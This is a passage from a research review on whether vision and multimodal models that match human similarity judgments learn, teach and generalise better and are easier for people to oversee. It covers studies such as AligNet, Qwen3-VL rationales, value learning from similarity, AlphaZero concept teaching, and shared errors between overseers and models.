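A model that accepts both images and text can learn to explain a choice as well as make it. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-VL, with about 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, to do both. They started from the 66 dimensions that SPoSE had found in the THINGS choices. For each triplet, they used Mahner and colleagues' removal technique to find the dimension that most affected the human answer. A language model then wrote a short rationale based on that dimension, and Qwen3-VL learned to produce the rationale followed by the answer.

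The trained models matched people's choices on 56.2% to 57.0% of about 454,000 held-out triplets, and the smallest and largest models scored almost the same. They did better than the original models, whether those answered immediately or reasoned step by step. But as with linear probes, holding out triplets is a weaker test than holding out photographs.

E and colleagues inferred each rationale from an embedding fitted to the pooled choices of thousands of people, so the person who judged the triplet may have had another reason. Training a model to write "both are metallic" before its answer also doesn't ensure that metal determines the answer. A researcher could test this by changing the material in the photographs and seeing whether the choice changes.

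E and colleagues also found greater similarity to brain recordings, but their map of the brain replaces every decrease with a value close to zero. They say the decreases were negligible, though readers can't check this from the map.

### Gains and losses on other tasks

If human-like similarities are useful, they should help with tasks other than judging similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested one-shot learning, in which a classifier is trained on one labelled photograph per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of student model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on a pet-breed dataset rose 2.7-fold.

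All the students also improved on BREEDS, a set of tests in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles as dogs. The test categories weren't entirely new to the retrained networks, however, because BREEDS and AligNet's triplets both draw on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to mislabel, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

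As with the similarity scores, some of these gains could come from copying a strong teacher. But the teacher itself improved on BREEDS after training on triplets that its own transformed version had labelled, which counts against copying as the full explanation. Muttenthaler and colleagues treat this improvement as suggestive evidence that the human judgments helped, though the teacher gained the least of any network they tested.

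Training towards human judgments also made some results worse:

- **Fine distinctions.** The linear transformation lowered accuracy on fine triplets for five of the seven students. ViT-S dropped from 51.3% to 43.4%. Full AligNet retraining avoided these losses, though DINOv1 gained nothing from it.
- **Altered images.** SigLIP became slightly worse at recognising noisy or blurred photographs, and objects shown in drawings or sculptures. For its stronger successor, SigLIP2, the effect on unusual images was negligible or harmful.
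- **Small visual differences.** DINOv1 became worse at predicting how people judge distorted patches of an image, though it improved on patches that image-processing software had altered.
- **General questions.** The largest Qwen3-VL model fell from 87.4% to 83.9% on MMBench, a broad test of questions about images. It rose from 53.2% to 57.6% on MMMU, which is another such test.

The changes in Qwen3-VL are hard to attribute to the similarity judgments. E and colleagues mixed 80,000 odd-one-out examples with about 228,000 general ones to keep the model from forgetting other skills, and the general examples may have caused some of the gain on MMMU. The losses in SigLIP and SigLIP2 suggest that strong networks have less to gain. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgment has flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable in a technical system.

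### When the training data is also the measure

A high score on THINGS shows that a network developed human-like similarities in some other way only if it wasn't trained on people's choices from THINGS. After such training, the score partly reflects how well the network has learned to imitate those choices. It can still accurately measure how well the network predicts what people will choose, but it is no longer independent evidence that the network represents things as people do.

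A network can learn to reproduce human similarity judgments well and still lack much of what it needs to recognise objects. In one of the AligNet experiments, Muttenthaler and colleagues took a ViT-B with random weights and trained it only on the AligNet triplets. It came close to the pretrained students on THINGS, but labelled about 27% of ImageNet photographs correctly after one example per category, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

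A better test uses people, photographs and tasks that were not part of the training. The table gives ViT-B's results on four tests. The first two rows are percentages of matching choices, and the others are rank correlations.

| Test | What differs from the THINGS training data | Original | Control | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS triplets | very little | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| Coarse Levels triplets | people and photographs | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
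| Ratings of pairs from 0 to 10 | people, photographs and task | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Arrangements on a screen | people, photographs and task | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The gains on the last three tests show that the network did more than memorise answers about the THINGS photographs. But all four tests use human similarity judgments, so a network that had learned to imitate such judgments in general would also do well on them. Response times are further from the training data, since the students were not trained to predict them. They are still not fully independent of it, because the teacher learned from probabilities that reflect how much people disagree, and people tend to respond more slowly when they disagree.

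Another approach is to train on one kind of human data and test on another. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, trained networks to match the similarities between 150 kinds of object found in human brain scans. Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS then rose from 43.7% to 49.9%. The training included no odd-one-out choices, so the gain can't come from imitating the test, but it is modest. DINOv2 reaches 51.2% on THINGS without any human similarity data.

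### Similarity without similarity judgments

A network that has never trained on similarity judgments avoids this problem. Two studies from 2026 tried to produce human-like similarities without training on those judgments, by changing what the network had to learn.

Mehta and Bonner trained their networks on broad groups of ImageNet photographs. They made the groups by embedding the photographs with an existing network such as CLIP and finding the principal components of the embeddings. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gave two groups, and further splits on the second and third components gave four and then eight. A label for one of eight groups carries at most three bits of information about a photograph, compared with about ten for one of ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories.

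One study used RSA to compare its trained networks with the 66 human dimensions from THINGS. Networks trained on as few as eight groups matched people substantially better than the same architecture trained on 1,000 categories. The best network trained on broad groups also scored higher than every other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which were trained on far more photographs.

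When Mehta and Bonner simplified the 1,000-category network's representation by keeping only its strongest principal components, it didn't match the brain data as well as the networks trained on broad groups did. Simplification alone therefore doesn't seem to explain those networks' agreement with the brain. Groups based on raw pixels, which reflect properties such as brightness, also gave poor agreement with the brain.

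The test probably favours broad training, because random THINGS triplets mostly reveal broad categories. A network trained to separate eight large groups will make the differences between them a large part of its representation, and RSA gives most weight to whatever varies most. The high score is therefore good evidence that the network matches how people group unrelated objects, but weaker evidence that it matches how they compare similar ones, such as two dogs. Triplets of similar objects would be a useful next test.

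*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026) proposed a different cause. People constantly have to work out new rules from a few examples, so their representations may have the form that makes this easiest. To test the idea, the researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, which broke the network's activations into many separate features, each active for only a few images. They then turned each feature, such as "fabric items" or "small animals", into a task.

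During training, a model saw a sequence of photographs and predicted whether each one had the hidden feature. After each guess, it saw the correct answer, so it could gradually work out the rule. Each photograph first passed through a frozen image network and then a linear transformation, which the model learned along with the tasks. Afterwards, Demircan and colleagues kept only this transformation and compared the resulting representations with people's choices.

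The transformation improved predictions of odd-one-out choices on THINGS for all four image networks tested. It also improved predictions at every level of the Levels dataset, except that CLIP showed no clear difference on triplets from a single category. Another test used the representations to predict how people learn a hidden rule from feedback. Predictions improved for all four networks when people sorted objects into two categories. When people chose the more rewarding of two objects, predictions improved for two networks but showed no meaningful change for CLIP and SigLIP2.

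To help separate the effect of learning to learn from that of seeing many meaningful tasks, a control model was trained on the same tasks but with a separate output for each, so it never had to infer which rule applied. In most comparisons, it predicted people's behaviour less well than the model that learned to learn. Tasks based on textures and object parts also produced less human-like representations than tasks based on whole concepts.

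Neither study used similarity judgments for training, but human categories may still have influenced it indirectly. CLIP learned from captions written by people, which reflect how people group and name things. Mehta and Bonner found similar trends when they took their groups from DINOv3, which had learned from images without captions, so captions are unlikely to explain their whole result. Demircan and colleagues took all their tasks from CLIP, so it is unclear whether learning to learn would have the same effect with tasks from a network trained without human language.

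## Testing whether similarity helps people and models learn from each other

A network trained on human judgments learns to imitate people by reproducing their answers. Imitation can also mean learning from another system, as when a person learns a chess plan from a program. A system can reproduce answers well and still learn poorly, like the ViT-B trained only on AligNet's triplets.

Studies of learning also differ in whether they test copying, generalisation or understanding. A learner generalises when it answers correctly about new cases, rather than only repeating its teacher's answers. Understanding requires more, such as being able to explain an answer or recognise when a rule doesn't apply.

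### Learning categories from a few photographs

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. The alchemist knows the materials well but would probably learn little, because he has the wrong ideas about how they work. A network that learns a category from a few labelled photographs may have the same problem if it doesn't group things as people do.

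They turned this idea into a calculation about two people, Alice and Bob. Alice can see a new object, and Bob has to work out where it belongs among objects that both already know. He can ask only whether it is more like one known object than another, such as a dog or a car. Suppose a share ε of Alice's answers are the opposite of what would be true in Bob's representation. Each answer then carries

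C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information, and the number of questions Bob needs grows in proportion to 1/C.

| Share of answers reversed (ε) | Bits per answer | Questions needed, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The table is symmetrical because Bob can correct for consistent disagreement. If he knows that 90% of Alice's answers are reversed, he can reverse them all and be right 90% of the time. If 50% are reversed, he can't learn anything from them. Learning should therefore be easiest when similarity is very high or very low, which gives a U-shaped curve.

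To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how closely 491 image networks matched the similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected. They then trained classifiers on each network's representations, using 1 to 80 labelled photographs per category in CIFAR-100. The five networks most similar to people did best with every number of examples, and networks with low similarity tended to do better than those with moderate similarity. The same pattern appeared when the networks labelled unusual images without further training. The table gives the percentage they labelled correctly.

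| Images | Five most similar networks | Five nearest the average | Five least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that networks tend to mislabel) | 60 | 10 | 31 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 62 | 39 | 51 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 48 | 27 | 38 |

These groups of five exaggerate the effect, because they leave out most of the networks and may differ in general ability. Across all 491 networks, and after a correction for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the squared distance from average similarity correlated only 0.17 to 0.24 with accuracy on these images, or about 3% to 6% of the variance. Similarity predicted one-shot learning on CIFAR-100 better, accounting for about 20% of the variance. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people had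 rated.

The U-shape is also weaker support for the theory than it seems. The theory predicts the lowest point at 50% agreement, where two representations are unrelated, but the test placed it at the average similarity of the 491 networks. The theory can explain why the least similar networks learned well only if they disagreed with people on most comparisons, and a U-shape around the average doesn't show that they did. Another explanation is that some networks have useful features but weight them very differently from people, and a classifier can correct the weights. All the BEiT networks had very low similarity and learned well from few examples, so the left side of the U may partly reflect how that family was designed.

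The results are correlational. AligNet's one-shot gains are better evidence that raising similarity helps, because they came from changing the same networks rather than comparing different ones. Both studies tested networks on new photographs, so they measure learning by a network, but neither shows that people learn more easily from a similar network. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high similarity is often sufficient for learning well from few examples but isn't necessary. They also expect it to help little in fields such as protein folding, where human representations are a poor guide.

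### Learning what people value

An assistant that learns a person's values from their reactions may do harm while learning. If the person objects when the assistant steals sweets, it should also become less likely to steal money. Whether that happens depends on how similar the two actions are in its representation.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, worked out a simple case. Suppose an agent knows people's ratings of two actions, y₁ and y₂, measured from a neutral value of zero. If the new action has a similarity of g to each known one, and the known actions have a similarity of k to each other, the agent predicts a rating of

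g(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k).

For example, suppose stealing a coin is rated −30, refusing to pay a taxi driver is rated −40, and k is 0.5. If g is 0.6 for a third dishonest action, the prediction is −28. An agent that sees little connection and sets g to 0.1 predicts −4.7, so it treats the action as almost harmless. An equally large error in k changes the prediction less. With g still at 0.6, setting k to 0 instead of 0.5 gives −42, which is off by 14 points rather than 23.

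For the main experiment, 200 people rated the similarity of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Another 200 people, 20 for each of ten qualities, rated the actions from 0 to 100. Each agent was a simple learning program with a fixed table of similarities from one of 20 language models. The tables' rank correlations with people's similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

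Each agent made 1,000 choices. Each time, it picked from ten options drawn from 25 of the actions and received the average human rating of its pick, plus some noise. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. The table shows how an agent's similarity to people correlated with its results for six of the ten qualities. A "bad" action is one that people rated below 50.

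| Quality | Average rating while learning | Number of bad actions while learning | Average rating on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The last column tests learning rather than copying, because the agents had received no ratings of those actions. Agents with more human-like similarities did better for every quality except difficulty, where Wynn and colleagues found no significant effect. They suspect that people differ too much in how hard they find an action. For morality, the correlation rose to 0.77 when they counted only similarities between old and new actions, and was 0.50 when they counted only those among old actions. This difference fits the calculation above.

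The evidence on safety during learning is more mixed. For morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, agents with more human-like similarities took more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues report that the extra actions scored just below the cutoff of 50 and that these agents took far fewer of the worst actions. So whether similarity made learning safer depends on the cutoff for a bad action.

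Wynn and colleagues also gradually moved each language model's similarities towards the human ones. The agents improved in every case, which suggests that the similarities themselves were responsible for the results. But human similarities are not the best choice for every task. When the reward was the length of an action's description, agents with length-based similarities earned an average of 80 while learning, compared with 70 for agents with human similarities.

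However, people may consider right and wrong when they judge how similar two actions are. Someone might rate stealing a coin and refusing to pay a driver as similar because both are dishonest. If so, these similarity ratings contain some of the values the agent is supposed to learn, and the benefit may be smaller for actions that people compare on other grounds.

The effect was also much weaker in chat models. Wynn and colleagues described the task in words to nine of them, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3, and found a correlation of only 0.1 between similarity and average reward. Developers had already trained these chatbots on human preferences, and most of the models took less than one immoral action on average, so there was little room for improvement. The result is weak evidence about whether similarity would help with a harder task.

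### Inferring a preference from someone's route

A model can also learn what people want by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate a person's goals this way, usually assuming that the person plans well and knows the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses an example to show how this can fail. Alice wants a coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. On some days she can reach the bakery only by walking through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know that any buildings are unlocked.

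Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips. On the first, the bakery and the restaurant are both accessible from the street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is behind buildings and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and that when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as in the study.

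| Alice's preference | Does she know about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| bakery | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| bakery | no | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| restaurant | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| restaurant | no | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the buildings compares 0.009 with 0.081 and gives the bakery a probability of 10%. An observer who considers all four rows equally likely beforehand gives it 0.909/1.09, or 83%. This second observer still needs a reasonable idea of how common it is not to know about the buildings. If the observer thinks that 95% of people know about them, the probability for the bakery falls to 40%.

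Rane and colleagues also calculated how costly this kind of error can be. If someone plans with a mistaken picture of the world and the observer ignores the mistake, the loss in performance can be as large as

γ · R · D / (1 − γ)².

R is the largest possible reward, D measures how far the person's picture differs from reality, and γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes distant rewards matter more, raises this limit 110-fold. The limit is a worst case, and the typical loss may be far smaller.

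In simulations on three small maps, a program that considered both preference and knowledge identified the preferred goal in all four scenarios. A program that considered only preference was confidently wrong in the scenario corresponding to Alice's. Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. In that scenario, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with at least 98% in the other three. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might not notice the shortcuts, so the result shows that people can consider this possibility when told about it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

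This experiment tests whether an observer understands why someone acted, in a very simple setting. It didn't measure representational similarity. The successful program had information about the unlocked buildings and allowed for the possibility that Alice didn't know about them, so it did not share her picture of the city. An observer who shared her mistake would also have inferred her preference correctly, but couldn't have explained the route of someone who walked through a building. The study therefore supports modelling how another person represents a situation, which is different from representing it the same way.

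Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The coffee example supports a narrower version of this claim, because it includes only one missing concept, which the researchers built into the program. A real observer would have to work out which of many concepts a person lacks.

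Another objection to both value-learning experiments is that they reduce what people want to a single reward score. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that such scores lose the hierarchical structure of human values. Two people could give an action the same score for different reasons and then disagree about the next action. A learner with human-like similarities could therefore predict ratings well without knowing how someone's values relate to one another.

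### When a less accurate teacher does as well

The studies so far concern models that learn from people. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) reversed the roles and had a simple program teach people. The students saw a grid of items from several hidden categories, each filling either a column or a quarter of the grid. The teacher revealed the label of one item per category, and the students had to label the rest.

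The teacher chose the item nearest the centre of each category on its own grid. If the student's grid was the same, this was usually a helpful example. To reduce similarity, the researchers shuffled the items on the teacher's grid. An item at the centre of a category for the teacher could then be at the edge for the student, close to items from another category. A student who gave each item the label of its nearest revealed neighbour would make many mistakes, even though every revealed label was correct.

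The study had 480 participants, 20 in each of 24 conditions. Some saw a grid of blank cells, and others saw stick-figure dinosaurs whose features varied across the grid. Students generally did better with a more similar teacher, though the pattern was less clear when the categories were columns. In that case, the correlation between similarity and average accuracy was 0.86 for dinosaurs and 0.59 for blank cells. With only six levels of similarity, the second correlation was not significant. Several participants seemed to expect other layouts and labelled the grid in tile-like patterns.

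Similarity between teacher and student could make up for many of the teacher's errors. Students reached about the same accuracy with an error-free teacher whose similarity was 0.3 as with a teacher whose error rate was 40% and similarity was 0.8. In simulations with artificial students, some inaccurate but similar teachers did better than more accurate but dissimilar ones, as long as the similar teachers' error rate wasn't too high.

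But participants learned only from correct labels. The researchers simulated the teacher's errors afterwards by changing some of the true labels and rescoring the students' answers. For example, if a student had labelled 90% of items correctly in a task with four categories, randomly changing 40% of the true labels would lower the expected score to about 55%. This is a reasonable first estimate, but a wrong label seen during learning might mislead a student about a whole category, or the student might notice it and stop trusting the teacher.

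The simulations also suggest that the practical benefit of similarity may be small when accurate teachers are available. Sucholutsky and colleagues assigned 1,000 artificial students to 30 teachers in two kinds of simulated school. Students assigned by both similarity and accuracy averaged 38% in one school and 39% in the other, compared with 37% and 39% when everyone had the most accurate teacher. The best students gained more. In the second school, the top tenth rose from 57% to 61%.

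A teacher that can work out a student's representation doesn't need to share it. In another simulation, the teacher tried 100 sets of examples on models of its students and chose the set that worked best on average. With a single student, this worked as well as sharing the student's representation. Accuracy fell quickly as the class grew, because no set of examples suited every student.

The human experiment measures learning, since students had to label items the teacher hadn't labelled. It doesn't test understanding, and it covers only one short lesson in which students kept their original representations. A longer course might change how students see the items and make a teacher who was initially unlike them easier to follow.

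### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

People may also want to learn from a model because it represents something they don't. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to extract concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. The study appeared in *PNAS* in 2025, but the figures here are from the 2023 preprint.

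They first looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the moves it chose from the alternatives it rejected. For each concept, they found the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the chosen and rejected sequences of moves. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. The weaker version improved much less when they trained it on random positions instead. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
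- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct its vector better than activations from human games could. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows the percentage of puzzles on which they chose AlphaZero's move.

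| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The first three attempted 12 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 12 after, while the fourth attempted 16 each time and got one more right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and they describe no comparison group that tried both sets without seeing the solutions. Some of the gain could therefore come from easier puzzles, or from players learning to expect unusual moves.

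The players couldn't simply copy earlier answers because the positions were new, but a correct answer still meant choosing AlphaZero's move. Their comments give some evidence of understanding. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, then retreated the bishop. A grandmaster who had moved the bishop directly to its final square could explain, after seeing the solution, why the weakness mattered. That player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four afterwards.

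Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the score may miss some of what they had learned.

The experiment suggests that people can learn at least some concepts they don't already share with a model, so high similarity beforehand may not be necessary. It doesn't show how many such concepts people could learn, because the filters removed about 98% of the candidates and the students were among the best players in the world. The researchers also didn't measure the players' representations. They judged whether a concept was new to humans by looking at how AlphaZero's network represented positions from human games, but a grandmaster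 may know ideas that rarely appear in those games.

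## Testing whether similarity makes a model easier to oversee

Unlike the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero, who could assume that its moves were good, an overseer has to decide when to trust a model and when to step in. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a system should have if people are to stay in control of it and bear moral responsibility for what it does. One is that people and AI systems have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system and its context, which covers much more than any similarity score measures.

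### What compatible representations would have to include

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use "representation" to mean roughly a mental model of the task, who does which part of it, the desired outcome, the surroundings, what each side can and can't do, and the human reasons that should guide the system. In their example, the driver of an automated car believes the car has control, while the car's software treats the driver as having control. The car would still crash even if the driver and the software grouped photographs of roads, trucks and pedestrians in exactly the same way.

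Other parts of the requirement are closer to what a similarity score measures. The car's designers have to decide whether it should register only a pedestrian's position and path, or also their height, age and intentions. In a second example, software scores job candidates from video interviews, and job seekers, employers and the software need to use the same definition of competence. A researcher could test part of this match by asking an employer which of three candidates is least like the other two in teamwork and comparing the answers with the software's.

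Compatible representations also needn't be similar. A driver should know that the car's cameras work badly in fog, and the car should allow for the driver's slow reactions, but neither has to represent the road as the other does. Similarly, in the example of Alice and the unlocked buildings, the successful observer modelled her picture of the city without sharing it.

The four properties come from discussions among engineers, philosophers, computer scientists and designers who started from a philosophical theory of control. They are arguments about what control requires, so whether similarity contributes to it is a question for experiments. To make it testable, oversight can be split into three abilities:

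- **Predicting.** The overseer can say what the model will output for a new case.
- **Noticing errors.** The overseer can tell that an output is wrong without having an answer key.
- **Correcting.** The overseer can change the model so that it behaves as intended in this case and in others like it, without causing new errors elsewhere.

### Predicting what a model will do

The easiest way to predict a model is to assume that it will answer as a person would. This works exactly as often as the model and the person agree, so behavioural alignment automatically improves prediction. On the coarse triplets that Muttenthaler and colleagues used, someone who always predicted the majority answer would be right about the AligNet version of ViT-B 11.5 percentage points more often than about its control, without knowing how either network works. But the prediction is wrong whenever the network departs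 from the majority, and an overseer most needs to anticipate those cases.

To do better, an overseer has to learn where the model differs from people. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of learning with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with a network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images. During the learning phase, some participants also saw an explanation of each label, a map marking the parts of the image that most affected it. They didn't see maps during the test, so they couldn't read the answers off them. Another group saw maps that marked eye-catching regions and were unrelated to the network.

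Participants predicted a network's labels in three tasks, each with two possible labels. In the first, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the network's labels that participants saw were wrong, so someone who always gave the correct label would predict the network only half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, with two of the six explanation methods.

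| Task | No map | Unrelated map | SmoothGrad map | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62 | 59 | 74 | 82 |
| Leaves | 75 | 77 | 85 | 83 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60 | 56 | 56 | 54 |

The maps helped most when the network relied on something people could recognise once they knew where to look, such as snow. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which parts of an image influenced the network, but not which features of those parts mattered. For example, a map may mark a fox's ear without showing whether the network used its shape, its size or the colour of its fur. Maps were also less useful when the marked regions looked alike in both categories, which supports this explanation. Standard scores for how faithfully a map reflects the network didn't predict whether it would help people.

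This suggests that similarity might help. If a network used the features of an ear that people notice, a person who knew it was using the ear could guess which features those were. The experiment doesn't test this, because it compared explanations and used one network for each task. But a comparison of networks could reuse the experiment's way of measuring how well people predict a network's behavior.

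*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence. It proposes that people can predict even a complex algorithm if it relies on a concept that is available (people already have it), compact (it forms a single idea), and aligned (the algorithm applies it as people would). Participants predicted algorithms that met all three conditions with 85% accuracy, compared with 54% for the others. Most algorithms that failed even one condition were about as hard to predict as the baseline.

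Alignment in this sense concerns how an algorithm applies one concept, whereas a similarity score summarizes agreement across many. The result supports the idea that shared concepts help, but suggests they aren't enough. A network could share all 66 dimensions that SPoSE found in people's choices and still be hard to predict, because a given answer might depend on a dozen of them at once.

People can also predict which models show more of a trait while misjudging how much each one shows. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people predicted a chatbot's traits from its system prompt, the text that sets its role and manner. For empathy, their predictions correlated at 0.68 with a measure taken from the model's internal activations, but were systematically biased. For example, someone who predicts 8, 6 and 4 for chatbots that score 5, 3 and 1 has the order right but every level wrong. Such predictions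 would help an overseer pick the most empathetic chatbot, but not decide whether any of them is empathetic enough for a crisis line.

### Whether people can make sense of a network's features

Overseers may also be able to predict a network's behavior from its internal features if they can tell what those features respond to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people can do this for individual units in a large set of experiments. Networks that were larger or trained on more data were no easier to interpret, and changing the architecture or training scheme didn't help either. This approach assumes that each unit encodes its own feature, but a network may also spread a feature over many units.

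*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to testing whether similarity helps oversight. It compares six large vision models and finds no significant relationship between interpretability and performance on either of two benchmarks. But interpretability correlated strongly with agreement with people's coarse similarity judgments, which concern broad differences in meaning. The proposed explanation is that people find a feature easier to understand if it groups things they already consider broadly similar.

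Training on THINGS raises this kind of similarity, so the result is encouraging for AligNet. But the study included only six models, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The study also tested three kinds of alignment, which made it more likely to find a strong correlation by chance. The models also differ in many other ways. A person who can say what a feature responds to may still be unable to predict the output, because it depends on how the network combines its features.

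A related property, convexity, can be measured without human participants. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has argued that human concepts form convex regions, which makes them easier to generalise and communicate. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that agree with people also have convex concepts. They linked each photograph to its ten nearest neighbours in a layer, then found the shortest chain of links between two photographs from the same category, such as animals. A category is more convex when more of the photographs along these chains also belong to it.

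In the early layers of the networks, convexity and odd-one-out accuracy rose together. In the late layers of networks that had been trained further to label photographs, the two measures were strongly negatively correlated. The researchers then applied the "naive transform" that had damaged near neighbours in earlier work. In the last layer of six networks without the extra training, it raised odd-one-out accuracy by an average of 13.7 percentage points but convexity by only 3.1, and convexity fell in one network. By contrast, the extra training raised convexity by an average of 26.9 points and odd-one-out accuracy by 0.6, with changes in accuracy ranging from −7.4 to +10.0.

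So a network can gain a lot of one property without gaining much of the other. Even if the two were closely linked, we could conclude little about oversight without evidence that people understand networks with convex concepts better. Dorszewski and colleagues did not test this.

### Errors that the overseer shares

Similarity could make errors harder to notice. Suppose a person and a model each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each get 90 right. The person notices a wrong answer from the model whenever the person knows the right one. The more their errors fall on the same questions, the fewer of the model's errors the person notices.

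| Errors in common | Both right | They agree on | Model errors the person notices | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 10 of 10 | −0.11 |
| 1 (independent errors) | 81 | 82 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 85 | 90 | 5 of 10 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 1 |

If the errors are independent, the person shares about one of the model's ten errors and notices the other nine. If half the errors are shared, the two agree on 90 questions instead of 82, but the person notices only five errors. Sharing more errors also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. An answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time (81 of 82) if the errors are independent, but 94.4% (85 of 90) if half are shared.

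The change that hides errors also makes the model easier to predict. Someone who predicts that the model will give the same answer they would is right 82 times in the second row and 90 times in the third. If an experiment measured only prediction, the model with shared errors would appear easier to oversee.

The effect on final answers depends on what the person does about a disagreement. If they look up the correct answer each time, they make 18 checks and miss one error when the errors are independent. When half the errors are shared, they make only 10 checks but miss five errors. A more accurate model can still leave more errors unnoticed than a less accurate one with independent errors. If it got 96 answers right and shared two of its four errors with the person, those two would go unnoticed.

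The last column of the table measures how far two systems err on the same cases beyond what their accuracy makes likely:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Error consistency counts two systems as agreeing on an item when both are right or both are wrong. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If half of each system's errors fall on the same items, the observed agreement is 0.90 and error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. When a question has more than two possible answers, error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, even though an overseer who saw them would have a reason to check.

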